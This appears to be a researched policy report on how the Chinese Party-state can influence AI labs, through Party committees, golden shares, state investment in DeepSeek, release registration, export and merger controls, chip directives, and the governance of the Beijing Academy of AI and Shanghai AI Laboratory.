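The argument that Party committees control companies starts with the Party's stated aims. Johnson's *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* describes a massive effort from mid-2021 to restore the Party's political authority across the economy, after regulators had already acted against Alibaba and other large companies. The China Leadership Monitor quotes *The Economist*'s summary of Xi's idea, which is to give private companies "more party discipline" and state-owned companies more market discipline. These aims don't establish whether a branch in a software company can achieve them. Asia Times' *Party penetration deepens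 in China's private sector* is more cautious and calls the branches a "potential lever" that the government could use alongside financial and regulatory tools.

Some evidence from inside companies also supports this interpretation. Employees of leading e-commerce, entertainment and social media companies told Elliott Zaagman, for a Lowy Institute article published in about 2018, that their companies had begun to emphasise the chief executive's role as head of the Party committee. Business leaders were expected to serve both the company's interests and the Party's, under a principle known as "one post, double duty". According to a leaked recording or transcript from March of that year, Wang Xiaochuan, then chief executive of the search engine Sogou, warned that companies and the state would be "fused together". He expected requests to set up a Party committee or to let state investors buy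 a stake.

Zaagman also reports that in 2018 Zhao Weiguo, the head of the chipmaker Tsinghua Unigroup, lost his seat on the board of its parent, Tsinghua Holdings, to Unigroup's Party secretary. Tsinghua Holdings belonged to a state university, so the state was replacing someone at a company it already owned. The case is therefore poor evidence for what could happen at a company whose founder holds most of the votes.

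One argument that Party-building is a form of signalling is that companies benefit from it. An active Party organisation can make loans easier to get and help the owner join the advisory and legislative bodies where entrepreneurs meet officials. In early 2020 Shenzhen's internet sector Party committee recommended 17 entrepreneurs for such bodies. Xu Zewei, the founder of the financial technology company 91finance, told the *Financial Times* in 2018 that Party-building had "always been very good for corporate development".

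Zhou Hongyi, the president of the cybersecurity company 360 Group, is not a member of the Communist Party. He belongs to the Jiusan Society, one of the minor parties that the Communist Party permits. His company formed a Communist Party organisation in 2011, and in 2018 he joined the national political advisory body. Four years later he used his seat to propose digital security services for Chinese cities, a field in which 360 has an advantage over its rivals. Ma treats the seat as a benefit of the company's Party-building, though running one of China's largest security companies probably also helped Zhou get it.

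Charter amendments also help test whether companies are signalling loyalty or submitting to Party control, because a company that only wants to look loyal can choose wording that commits it to very little. The legal scholars Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt studied the early amendments in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*. Listed private companies did not have to adopt them, and those with political connections were more likely to do so. This fits signalling better than control, since the Party would have had more reason to impose itself on companies it did not already know well. Later figures also fit signalling better, since most of the companies that had amended their charters by 2022 chose the standard text, which commits them to nothing new. It is harder to explain the minority that gave the Party organisation wider powers as only signalling loyalty.

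However, owners also see drawbacks in political ties. CSIS's *Unpacking Linkages Between the Chinese State and Private Firms* describes a 2019 experiment in which the economists Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu asked Chinese companies about potential investors. On average, the companies disliked investors with government ties, especially those with ties to the central government. They showed no significant dislike of ties to local governments below the provincial level, perhaps because they expected those governments to care more about business. The experiment covered investors rather than Party organisations, but it suggests why an owner might accept a Party committee run by the company's own managers, since such a committee shows loyalty without giving an outsider a vote.

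Many of the facts fit both interpretations. A manager who is also Party secretary can bring the Party's wishes into the company or keep them from affecting the business. The journalist Richard McGregor wrote in 2010 that managers in this position tended to put commercial interests first and repeat the speeches of Party leaders. Ma, citing 2020 work by Mitchell and Liu, adds that companies can easily bypass a secretary who is not a senior manager. She believes Party organisations have become stronger since Xi took power, but most of her examples concern content and recruitment rather than business strategy.

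The best-known open conflict between the Party and a company involves Alibaba. Its founder, Jack Ma, is a Party member, and the company had taken an active part in Party-building since 2000. In October 2020, Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators and state banks. The securities regulator then stopped an estimated $37 billion share offering by Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant, and in 2021 Alibaba received a record fine of about 18 billion yuan for monopolistic practices. Two decades of Party-building had not prevented Ma's criticism or protected the company from punishment. The Party leadership acted through regulators, and Alibaba's own Party committee played no known part.

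There is therefore good evidence for the control interpretation in online content and for the signalling interpretation in most other business. The committees' role could change without any new law, because a committee can do very little for years and then act on an order from above. McGregor described Party organisations in private companies as sleeper cells that the Party could activate in a crisis. No AI company is known to have faced such an order through its Party organisation.

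### How close the evidence comes to a laboratory

Of the five choices in an AI laboratory, approving a release is closest to what Party organisations are known to do. NetEase's content patrol and Weibo's Party-member moderators both deal with what the public may see. A chatbot's answers are also content, so a company might reasonably ask the same people to check them before a launch. They would then have influence over whether the model is judged politically acceptable, but no particular skill in judging whether it could help someone build a weapon or could escape its operators' control.

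A Party organisation that can recommend a chief scientist can indirectly have some influence on what the laboratory tries to build. Ma's evidence shows at most that it can recommend candidates, while the board and managers still make the appointment.

Ma writes that the Party can monitor a company's investment plans through its Party organisation. Officials could therefore learn early that a company plans to buy a large number of chips. This would give them much less power than deciding on the purchase, and there is no sign that Party organisations have any say in how a private company divides its chips among research teams.

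The other two choices are approving a training run and stopping work on safety grounds. No Party organisation in a private AI company is known to have authorised, delayed or halted a run, or to have backed or overruled a safety team. These companies publish little about their internal decisions, so such a case could have happened without outsiders hearing of it.

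## State shares, licences and direct orders

Officials can influence a private AI laboratory without going through its Party committee. A regulator can refuse a licence or summon the founder, a state fund can buy a stake with special rights, a ministry can block a sale, and a city can pay for computing power. The Party controls senior appointments in all these bodies, so these officials still answer to it. Unlike a company's Party secretary, they do not depend on the company's owner for a salary.

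### The order that stopped Ant Group

The halted listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group is a good test of which channel matters most. Ant planned to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. Jack Ma criticised the regulators in his speech on 24 October. On 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing the next day, saying that the summons and regulatory changes might prevent Ant from meeting the listing requirements. Ant then halted its Hong Kong listing too.

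The exchange, which the securities regulator supervises, issued the formal order, but the decision may have come from higher up. The *Wall Street Journal* reported later that month, citing Chinese officials, that Xi Jinping had personally decided to halt the listing. The government never confirmed this, and the regulators had their own reasons to act, since Ant arranged a vast number of loans while banks carried most of the risk. The company's Party committee plays no part in either account. A committee had no legal power to stop a share sale, which the exchange could do just by issuing a notice.

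Regulators also routinely summon companies to meetings. The Cyberspace Administration of China and other regulators held 8,608 such meetings in 2022 and 11,159 in 2024, by von Carnap's count. Most presumably concern small matters, but officials use them to tell companies what they want before imposing a penalty.

In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance to close a popular joke app. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, published a letter of self-criticism in which he admitted failures in moderation, pledged loyalty to socialist values and promised to strengthen Party-building in the company. In this case the regulator acted directly rather than through the Party committee, and its order gave the committee more influence.

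### How a golden share works

A golden share gives the state a regular role inside a company. The company usually sells about 1 percent of a subsidiary, often one that needs content licences, to a state-backed investor, typically a vehicle such as the China Internet Investment Fund. The investor gets rights far beyond those of an ordinary 1 percent shareholder. According to von Carnap, they can include appointing a director, vetoing certain decisions and censoring content. The cyberspace administration uses these rights, and the company may get easier access to licences in return.

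The best-documented case is at ByteDance. In April 2021 a company owned by state bodies bought 1 percent of the main Beijing subsidiary, now called Beijing Douyin Information Service, for about 2 million yuan. The buyer could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and chose an official from the cyberspace administration. According to press accounts, this director has a vote on business strategy, investment and senior appointments, as well as a say over content. The other two directors can outvote the official unless the charter requires unanimity. ByteDance says the stake meets licensing rules in China and doesn't affect its business abroad.

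In January 2023 a state investor took 1 percent of Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba unit with interests in online video and web browsing, and a new director joined its board. Tencent's unit Shenzhen Yayue has a similar state shareholder, but that shareholder's decision-making powers are much less clear.

These rights apply to the subsidiary, so a state director has formal power over an AI model only if that subsidiary develops or runs it. The known cases mainly concern news, video and social media. Von Carnap found only vague reports of a golden share at SenseTime, and his list of confirmed cases includes none of the AI start-ups. A golden share could still affect a chatbot's release, because a director who oversees content has reason to ask what the chatbot will say.

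### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek had no outside investors until 2026, as Liang Wenfeng's investment company had paid for everything. DeepSeek then raised money twice within a few months, and state investors took part both times.

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, registered in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | About 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
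| Liang Wenfeng | About 20 billion yuan | None reported |
| Tencent | About 10 billion yuan | About 10 billion yuan |
| CATL, a battery maker | About 5 billion yuan | About 10 billion yuan |
| State AI fund | About 1 billion yuan | About 1 billion yuan |
| All state investors | 2% of the money | 27% of the money |
| Value of the company afterwards | 330 to 400 billion yuan | About 615 billion yuan |

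DeepSeek had not disclosed the size of the second round when its new investors appeared in the company registry (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*). The amounts therefore come from press reports and people close to the deals.

The Information, an American technology news site, reported on DeepSeek's first funding round on 15 June 2026, citing two people with direct knowledge. Most investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages. They own a share of the partnership, which owns part of DeepSeek, and they can't sell for five years. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, a Reuters story, relays the report that these investors have no votes. Only the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a government-backed fund set up in early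 2025, invested in DeepSeek directly. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

The *Wall Street Journal* then confirmed the direct investment from its own sources. Its article, which appears in Mint as *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, reports that the state fund is investing around $150 million directly, while most other investors go through the partnership. The article does not mention votes, so the claim about votes seems to rest mainly on The Information's account. The claim is plausible, since shares held directly normally carry votes.

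The fund's vote also gives it much less than control, since it bought roughly 0.3 percent of DeepSeek. CIW infers that the fund's position covers the company's plans for its models, its licences and its foreign deals, but nobody has published terms that give the fund a veto or a board seat. Without such terms, Liang could outvote it on every question.

The state had apparently wanted a larger part, and the fund at one point planned to lead the round, according to the *Journal*'s sources. But Liang led it himself, with around 20 billion yuan of his own money. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang told investors DeepSeek would pursue AGI and had no interest in anything that did not make its models more intelligent. As far as anyone outside the company can tell, officials did not choose that goal for him.

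DeepSeek's second funding round began in mid-July with a target of 50 billion yuan and raised about twice that, with far more state money than the first. China Mobile, China Telecom and the brokerage CITIC Securities invested through a second partnership. 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that they received no votes. According to 杨 (2026) in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, at least one state investor stayed out because it could not accept this structure. Other investors who asked for better terms were told there was no room to negotiate.

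The state AI fund put in another 1 billion yuan, according to Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology outlet relaying The Information's figures. Zhidongxi did not say whether the money came with voting rights. Based on the registry figures, the fund again appears to have invested directly. 杨 names all 31 new partners in the second partnership, and the fund is not one of them. DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal sum used to calculate each owner's stake, rose by 3.471 million yuan, but the partnership's 17.265 percent stake accounts for only about 3.439 million. The rest equals some 0.16 percent of the company, which would be worth about 1 billion yuan at the new valuation, almost exactly the fund's reported investment.

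The second round therefore left the arrangement made in June in place. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* also says that most outside investors have no votes and describes the national fund as the exception. Liang owns 99 percent of the firm that manages both partnerships (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*). IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* cites an estimate that he still holds about 67.4 percent of DeepSeek directly and indirectly. Chinese company law requires two thirds of the votes for the biggest changes, such as a merger or a new charter. Liang probably controls well over two thirds, because the firm that manages the partnerships also decides how they vote.

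DeepSeek may soon need official approval to list its shares. It has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, where Ant had also planned to list, and 刘 reports that it plans to file the papers by the end of 2026. The exchange and the securities regulator could delay DeepSeek's listing as they did Ant's, regardless of how Liang and the other shareholders voted.

### Permission to release a model

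Regulators have their clearest formal power over an AI laboratory when it wants to offer a model to the public. China's interim measures on generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the cyberspace administration for any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, these rules cover almost every general chatbot.

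The company first tests its own model and sends the results to the cyberspace office of its province. That office can run its own tests before passing the application to the national administration. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. A separate set contains questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. Many of the risks the standard lists concern political content, while others include discrimination, privacy and commercial violations.

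The process can delay a release. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the first group of companies received approval. The cyberspace administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so registration has not kept many companies out of the market. But Baidu's managers still needed the administration's approval to launch the product widely, even if their Party committee fully supported them.

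Registration starts too late to control what a laboratory builds. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a very capable model and use it for its own research without registering. The rules are also hard to apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a laboratory can publish the files without running a chatbot.

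A safety researcher could delay a release by refusing to certify the assessment's test results, but only if the company's managers assign the researcher that job. Like NetEase's content patrol, the assessment mainly concerns what the public may see.

### Keeping companies and models in China

Government agencies can also block the sale of an AI company. Manus, a company whose AI agent carries out tasks such as research and programming, started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, agreed to buy it that December, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's Commerce Ministry announced a review in January 2026. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main planning agency, prohibited the purchase under foreign investment rules and told the parties to withdraw.

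The government's decision overrode the founders of Manus, who had already agreed to the sale, and it applied even though the company had moved to Singapore. The decision concerned who may own a Chinese-built AI company and did not specify what Manus should develop next.

The Commerce Ministry could also restrict the models themselves. It reportedly held talks with AI companies in 2026 about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Such talks can put pressure on a company, but they are not an order, and no public rule is known to have followed. To impose limits, the ministry could use its list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. Algorithms that recommend content to users were added to the list in August 2020, which gave Beijing a say in whether ByteDance could sell TikTok's American business.

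An export rule on models would take part of the release decision away from the laboratory. It would especially affect companies that publish open weights, because they can't keep foreigners from downloading a file that anyone in China can share. An order issued after release would do little good, so officials who wanted to restrict a model would have to act earlier, and they would need to know what the laboratory was about to publish.

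### Chips and public money

The state also provides some of what laboratories need to train models. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups and a national network that is meant to pool computing power from public and private data centres. Local governments give companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting chips. Companies can refuse this help, so officials can't use it to compel them directly. But US export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, and a laboratory that relies on public computing power would find it hard to ignore the conditions attached.

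Officials have tried to influence which chips companies use. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei instead of the American company Nvidia. DeepSeek lost time to persistent technical problems with the Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia's for training, but it kept working with Huawei's for running the finished model. This is the closest known case of officials influencing a training run at a leading private laboratory.

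A month later the newspaper reported a firmer intervention. The cyberspace administration had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Because this order only took an option away, it did not depend on technical success. Such an order can limit every training run a company plans without anyone having to approve each run.

The state often directs recipients of public money less than the amount suggests. RAND says some of this support is wasteful, including how chips are distributed to companies. If officials allocate chips badly, they probably don't know much about which laboratories need them and for what. Officials running a central programme would need to know this before they could direct computing power to one project.

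### How closely the laboratories follow Beijing

On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of the US House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which examines the use of Chinese open-weight models in American companies. The report describes Chinese AI developers as increasingly under Beijing's direction, and the chairmen write in the foreword that these developers "answer to Beijing". They say that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help leading developers sustain heavy losses. They also describe cheap open models as part of a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China.

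The congressional committees are an interested party, because both chairmen are Republicans who want the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk infrastructure, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. These companies can explain why they use Chinese models, but they are poor sources on who makes decisions in Chinese laboratories. The committees also drew on public research and on classified briefings that outsiders can't check.

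The chairmen's claim about state support is easier to accept than their claim about obedience. State bodies provided 27 percent of the money in DeepSeek's second round, but all except the AI fund accepted a deal without votes. The foreword also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. The chairmen see this as the next step after making customers dependent. It could equally mean that some officials want Chinese models to spread while others want to keep them at home.

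The opposite view is that outsiders overestimate how closely the laboratories follow Beijing, and RAND gives it some support. Its researchers credit private technology companies with most of the growth in Chinese AI and say that Beijing talks more about industrial uses of AI than about AGI. Liang's promise to investors is therefore hard to explain as obedience to a central plan. He made it in May 2026, before the state fund bought its stake.

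Zhipu is an example of why "state-backed" can be a misleading description. The company is based in Beijing, but in March 2025 investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu announced investments of more than 1 billion, 500 million and 300 million yuan. City governments compete with one another for offices, jobs and tax revenue, and they make such investments partly to attract them. A city that wants a Zhipu office has little reason to push the company to give up profitable work for a national goal. Money from a central fund would be better evidence of national direction. Zhipu did raise money in 2023 from a fund backed by the national social security reserve, but a private investment firm managed the fund.

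City backing doesn't make Zhipu independent, however, because city leaders also belong to the cadre system. If the central leadership made AGI a priority, their careers could depend on helping. The House committees devote an annex to Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force, but even a proven military connection would not show who decides what Zhipu trains, since a company can sell to an army without taking orders from it on everything else.

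Beijing has been better at stopping things than at directing research. It halted Ant's listing, blocked the sale of Manus and told companies not to buy certain chips. In each case officials only had to withhold permission or forbid a transaction. When they wanted DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips, they needed its engineers to make the plan work, and the engineers could not. An order to build AGI would depend on engineers in the same way. Ordering a company to stop a particular training run would be much simpler, provided officials knew about the run and wanted it stopped.

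## Who decides at Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI

City governments support two of China's best-known AI institutes, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Neither has an owner who controls most of the votes, as Liang Wenfeng does at DeepSeek, so their biggest decisions fall to a council, a Party committee or an appointed director.

The Beijing Academy is formally outside the state and has a council. Its Party organisation has no formal power to decide what the academy builds, although the city government can influence the academy through funding and a separate guidance committee. The Shanghai laboratory more likely has a Party committee that decides major matters. This is an inference, because neither the laboratory's legal registration nor its charter has been found.

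### Two systems for running an institute

Under the system called "director under the Party committee", the director manages the institute and the Party committee decides major matters. Under "director under a council", the director answers to a council of founders and experts, much as a chief executive answers to a board. *Learn from the Core Concepts of Enterprise Management* (Xu Qiang, Ding Shuai and Liu Zhengkun, 2025) describes the Party committee system as the main one in state institutes and the council system as the main one in non-state institutes. Central bodies run more than 450 research institutes and local governments more than 3,000, not counting the many university institutes.

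The article is a policy proposal rather than a survey, and Xu is probably not a neutral observer. *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy* (Deng, 2018) reports that a man of the same name headed Beijing's science and technology commission in 2018 and attended the Beijing Academy's opening ceremony. Xu is probably the same person, since he works for the city's political advisory body and gives an email address at the commission. If so, he knows well how Beijing designed its new institutes, but he also has a reason to present them favourably.

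In a state institute, the founding body chooses the director and the leaders of the Party committee, and approves the institute's plans and any disposal of major assets. The Party committee and the managers' regular meeting decide most other matters, including research directions, hiring and the use of research resources. Xu, Ding and Liu do not explain how the two divide these decisions. They recommend that institutes specify who decides each kind of major matter, which suggests that many have not done so.

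A director who isn't a Party member is in a weaker position under this system, because he or she can't vote in the committee that makes the largest decisions.

Under the council system, two Beijing institutes, one for brain science and one for quantum information, divide decisions between a board and the scientists. Each institute's board sets the research direction, chooses the director, sets the annual budget and decides how results are used commercially. The scientists decide whom to hire, which projects to pursue and what equipment to buy. As public institutions, both institutes belong to the state, but they have no state staffing quota, administrative rank or personnel budget. An institute's legal form is therefore a good but imperfect guide to how it makes decisions.

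An institute can have both a council and a Party committee, so the existence of a council doesn't show who decides. Xu, Ding and Liu want large state institutes to add a council of leading scientists, business people and officials from the founding body. The council would advise on research directions, budgets and major decisions, but the Party committee would still decide.

### How Party committees gained the power to decide

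Xu, Ding and Liu divide the history of Chinese research institutes into four stages. In the first, before market reforms began in 1978, managers worked under the Party committee, with little separation between the two. The government assigned people, money and materials, and the institutes carried out its tasks. This worked well for fixed assignments but gave the institutes little scope for other work.

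In the second stage, directors took charge. The three authors describe a burst of enthusiasm among researchers, followed by new problems. Some ministries turned their institutes into companies, which got better at developing technology but worse at basic research and at training top scientists. Other institutes opened businesses that their managers did not always know how to run. Many chased short-term goals and lost talented staff.

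Rules from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main organisation for basic research, show more clearly what a Party committee did when the director was in charge. The Academy's Beijing branch issued them for its own institutes in May 2009 (中国科学院北京分院, 2009). The committee was to support the director in using the post's legal powers and supervise whether the institute followed Party policy and the law. It took part in major decisions, but the rules did not give it the power to make them.

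The committee had more influence over appointments. It worked with the director to select, train and assess managers. When the institute wanted to appoint or dismiss a middle manager in a scientific or administrative post, the committee discussed the case and made a recommendation. It made the final decision only on Party posts, and it had to ask the director's opinion first.

The committee normally had five to nine members, drawn from institute leaders, scientists and managers who belonged to the Party. It voted on a proposal only if the institute's main leaders had discussed it beforehand and did not strongly disagree about it. On paper, a Party secretary therefore couldn't use the committee to outvote the director.

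The third stage began in 2011, when the central leadership sorted public institutions into three groups by whether they did administrative work, provided public services or ran a business. This reform mainly changed what the institutions were for and had less effect on who ran them.

The fourth stage began in 2017, when the science ministry, the labour ministry and the central office that controls state staffing issued guidance on the charters of research institutes under central bodies. As Xu, Ding and Liu summarise it, institutes were to separate decision-making from implementation and supervision, set up a council if conditions allowed, and define the Party organisation's role in running the institute.

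The three authors write that after this guidance, state institutes generally adopted the system in which the director works under the Party committee. The part of the guidance about councils had much less effect. Most institutes never set one up, and some of the councils that did appear had no real role.

However, the guidance may not have been the main cause. Xu, Ding and Liu do not quote a clause that required the change, and the guidance did not cover the more than 3,000 local institutes. The shift seems to have taken years. Their bibliography includes an October 2021 article in *Study Times*, a Party newspaper, which, judging by its title, is about why public research institutes should adopt this system, so someone evidently still needed to argue for it four years after the guidance. The general strengthening of Party committees, which also reached state-owned companies in these years,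 may have mattered just as much.

In 2009, a director who wanted to start a huge project had to involve the Party committee, but the committee could not formally block it. Under the present system, the director needs the committee's agreement. The Academy's 2009 rules could not prevent this change, because any conflicting central rule overrides Article 30.

Not every public institute has necessarily made the change, and only an institute's own charter can settle which system it uses.

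### The Beijing Academy of AI

The national science minister and Chen Jining, then Beijing's mayor, attended the opening of the Beijing Academy on 14 November 2018. Deng describes the academy as under the "direction and support" of the city and of Haidian, the district where many of Beijing's universities and technology companies are based. But it registered as a private non-enterprise unit, formally outside the state. The *BAAI* page on labindex, an anonymous online index of AI laboratories, lists Baidu, ByteDance, Xiaomi, Meituan and Megvii as founding members.

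This legal form keeps city officials off the academy's council. Xu, Ding and Liu write that civil servants may not join the council of such an institute. They don't explain why, but the likely reason is that a private non-enterprise unit should be independent of the government, which would be hard if officials helped run it.

Officials also face tighter limits than academics on outside posts in general. *关于改进和完善高校、科研院所领导人员兼职管理有关问题的问答*, an official question-and-answer document, explains the Party's policy for leaders of universities and research institutes. Leaders whom the state manages like civil servants must follow the older rules. The others may take outside posts related to their work, as long as their main job comes first. A professor who heads an institute could therefore join the academy's council more easily than an official from the science commission.

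The academy has a strategic guidance committee that considers its development strategy, major allocations of resources, the commercial use of results, and evaluation. Xu, Ding and Liu present this committee as the answer to the ban on civil servants, implying that officials can sit on it. They do not list its members, but they recommend that bodies of this kind include representatives of the funders, which for the academy would include the city.

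The academy also has an academic committee and an evaluation committee. In the three authors' general model, an academic committee of scientists from inside and outside the institute advises on research directions and the choice of leading scientists, and sets academic standards. An evaluation committee checks whether the research has met its goals and can bring in accountants and management experts to examine how the institute is run. Where possible, it also invites scientists from abroad. The authors do not say how often the academy's own committees meet or whether its director has ever ignored their advice.

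Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, was the first director of the Beijing Academy of AI. Wang Zhongyuan, previously a vice-president at the video company Kuaishou, took over in February 2024, according to labindex. A profile of Wang in the *Beijing News* (2026), published on 30 November in the series *AI浪潮录*, still links him to the academy in its headline.

It is less clear who chairs the council. labindex lists Huang as "board chairman", but also calls Zhang Hongjiang, a former chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, founder and chairman. Huang may have succeeded Zhang after stepping down as director. In an interview in Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025), Huang was still explaining the academy's mission, which he described as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do". This fits a senior role, but the page does not give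 his title. All three men come from universities or technology companies.

The city and the district support the academy, but how much they pay is uncertain. labindex estimates its annual budget at 3 to 5 billion yuan but gives no source. At the academy's conference in June 2026, Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, promised to coordinate resources and fully support AI innovators of all kinds, according to 千龙网's *2026北京智源大会开幕 殷勇出席并致辞* (2026). He did not announce a sum for the academy. Yin is also deputy secretary of the city's Party committee, so the government and the Party can both make their wishes known through him.

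The academy's need for computing power could make it more dependent on the city. The United States put the academy on a trade blacklist in March 2025, which makes American chips harder to buy. The academy has since started a project to build a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips, according to labindex. Whoever pays for the cluster will probably expect a say in how the academy uses it.

The Beijing Academy of AI almost certainly has a Party organisation, because it opened after the civil affairs ministry made Party-building documents a condition of registration. None of the sources on the academy names its Party secretary, so it is unclear whether the secretary is also a manager or council member.

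The state can also suddenly tighten its control over a formally independent body. Ji Xiaohua (2026), in the newspaper commentary *「超级智库」的前世今生*, describes a case outside AI. The China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a think tank that a former vice-premier founded in 2009, presented itself as independent and funded its research with 500 million yuan in membership fees. Its chairman, a former senior official, then fell from power. In January 2026 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences took over supervision of the centre from the state planning agency, and an official from the academy became the centre's Party secretary.

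Retired ministers and heads of state-owned companies had run the centre from the start, so it was closer to the state than the Beijing Academy is. Still, the authorities only needed to change its supervising body and install a Party secretary. If the Beijing Academy has a supervising body of this kind, they could do the same there without changing its registration as a private non-enterprise unit.

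### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Much less is certain about the Shanghai laboratory. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes it in its *Profile* as state-backed and as one of China's new-type R&D institutions, but the laboratory's legal form is not clear from that label.

Xu, Ding and Liu write that the great majority of new-type institutions are public institutions, so the best guess is that Shanghai AI Laboratory is one too. If so, its director most likely works under a Party committee. But Beijing's brain and quantum institutes are public institutions with boards, and Shanghai could have copied that arrangement.

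The only source here on the laboratory's origins is labindex's *PJLab*, which is too weak to rely on for anything important. It names Yu Qiao as director, while Zhou Bowen's university pages give the post to Zhou. According to *PJLab*, Shanghai's city government founded the laboratory in July 2020 with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and SenseTime. The page also describes it as a national laboratory and gives its official name as Pujiang Laboratory, which fits the letters "pj" in the laboratory's web address.

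The name Pujiang Laboratory matters because a national laboratory would presumably answer to the central government as well as the city. The two names might belong to a single organisation or to two bodies that share staff and leaders, a common arrangement in China. It is impossible to tell which without a founding document.

Sources differ by a few months on when Zhou Bowen became director. His Tsinghua University profile, *Bowen Zhou*, lists him as director from 1 April 2024. MERICS says he has been in charge since July 2024 and refers to his "inaugural speech" at the World AI Conference that month. Zhou probably took the job in April and first appeared in public as director at the conference.

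None of these sources explains who chose Zhou. If the laboratory is a public institution of the city, the city government or its Party committee would have made the appointment under cadre management. Zhou was an unusual choice for a state institute because he had spent 14 years at the American company IBM and four at the online retailer JD.com, and had then founded his own company, Frontis.ai.

Bowen Zhou's page at TsinghuaC3I, his research group, still listed him as founder of Frontis.ai in August 2026. This suggests that the state does not manage him like a civil servant, since civil servants face stricter rules on outside posts. It isn't proof, because a founder may no longer work at the company.

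In an interview with The Paper (2026), *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文*, Zhou said that young researchers in each field at the laboratory nominate the members of an academic committee. He said these committees jointly decide research directions, allocate resources and judge results, replacing the usual chain of command from institute head to group leader. In his account, only solving real problems counts, whatever a researcher's titles or honours.

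The laboratory also has a centre for exploratory research. A young researcher with an unusual idea must explain what is new about it but doesn't have to write a long application. If the centre accepts the idea, the researcher gets extra computing power and staff. A successful project can become one of the laboratory's main tasks or lead to a commercial product. Zhou also counts a project as a success if it shows that an approach doesn't work. He said one doctoral student led a larger team than some senior researchers did.

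If this is accurate, junior scientists at the laboratory have far more power than they would in a traditional state institute. But Zhou was describing his own laboratory to journalists, and he did not explain who above the committees chooses the laboratory's main tasks or can overrule a committee. A computer vision committee may decide how to use its chips but have no say in how many it gets.

Shanghai's Party leaders influence institutes by setting broad priorities. Shanghai Observer's *After the Plenum* (2026) reports that the city's Party committee adopted a policy document on AI on 24 July 2026. In September the committee's secretary, Chen Jining, visited another AI institute, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, which the city runs with a national ministry. Chen had earlier attended the opening of the Beijing Academy as Beijing's mayor.

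According to *加快向全球顶尖的人工智能学院进发！* (Shanghai municipal government, 2026), Chen told the institute to serve the country's strategic needs and take part in "organised research". He also asked for risky basic research, new model architectures and more work on AI for science. Almost any AI institute could claim to be doing these things already. In the published account, he did not tell the scientists which model to train or how to divide their chips. But a director who needs the city's money would have good reason to choose projects that fit the list.

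The table shows how much is still missing for both institutes. "Not found" does not mean that the information is secret.

| | Beijing Academy of AI | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | November 2018 | July 2020, according to labindex |
| Legal form | Private non-enterprise unit | Not found, probably a public institution |
| Founders | Five technology companies among the founding members, with city and district support | Shanghai city government, according to labindex |
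| Governing body | Council, with a strategic guidance committee | Not found |
| Director | Wang Zhongyuan | Zhou Bowen |
| Chair | Huang Tiejun or Zhang Hongjiang | Not found |
| Party secretary | Not found | Not found |
| Charter | Not found | Not found |

### Moving most of the chips to one training run

Suppose each institute has 10,000 chips and 20 research teams, and its director wants to use 8,000 of the chips for three months to train one very large model. The other teams would have to share the remaining 2,000 and postpone most of their experiments. No such decision is on record at either institute, so the steps below are inferred from the rules and from Xu, Ding and Liu's model.

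Who decides depends largely on whether the institute treats a training run as a major matter. The director could call it ordinary management, since the institute already owns the chips. At Beijing's brain and quantum institutes, for example, the board sets the research direction but scientists choose the projects, and a training run could count as either. But a run that uses 80 percent of the chips changes what the whole institute does for three months. A careful director would probably treat such a run as a major matter, at least so that others would share the blame if it failed.

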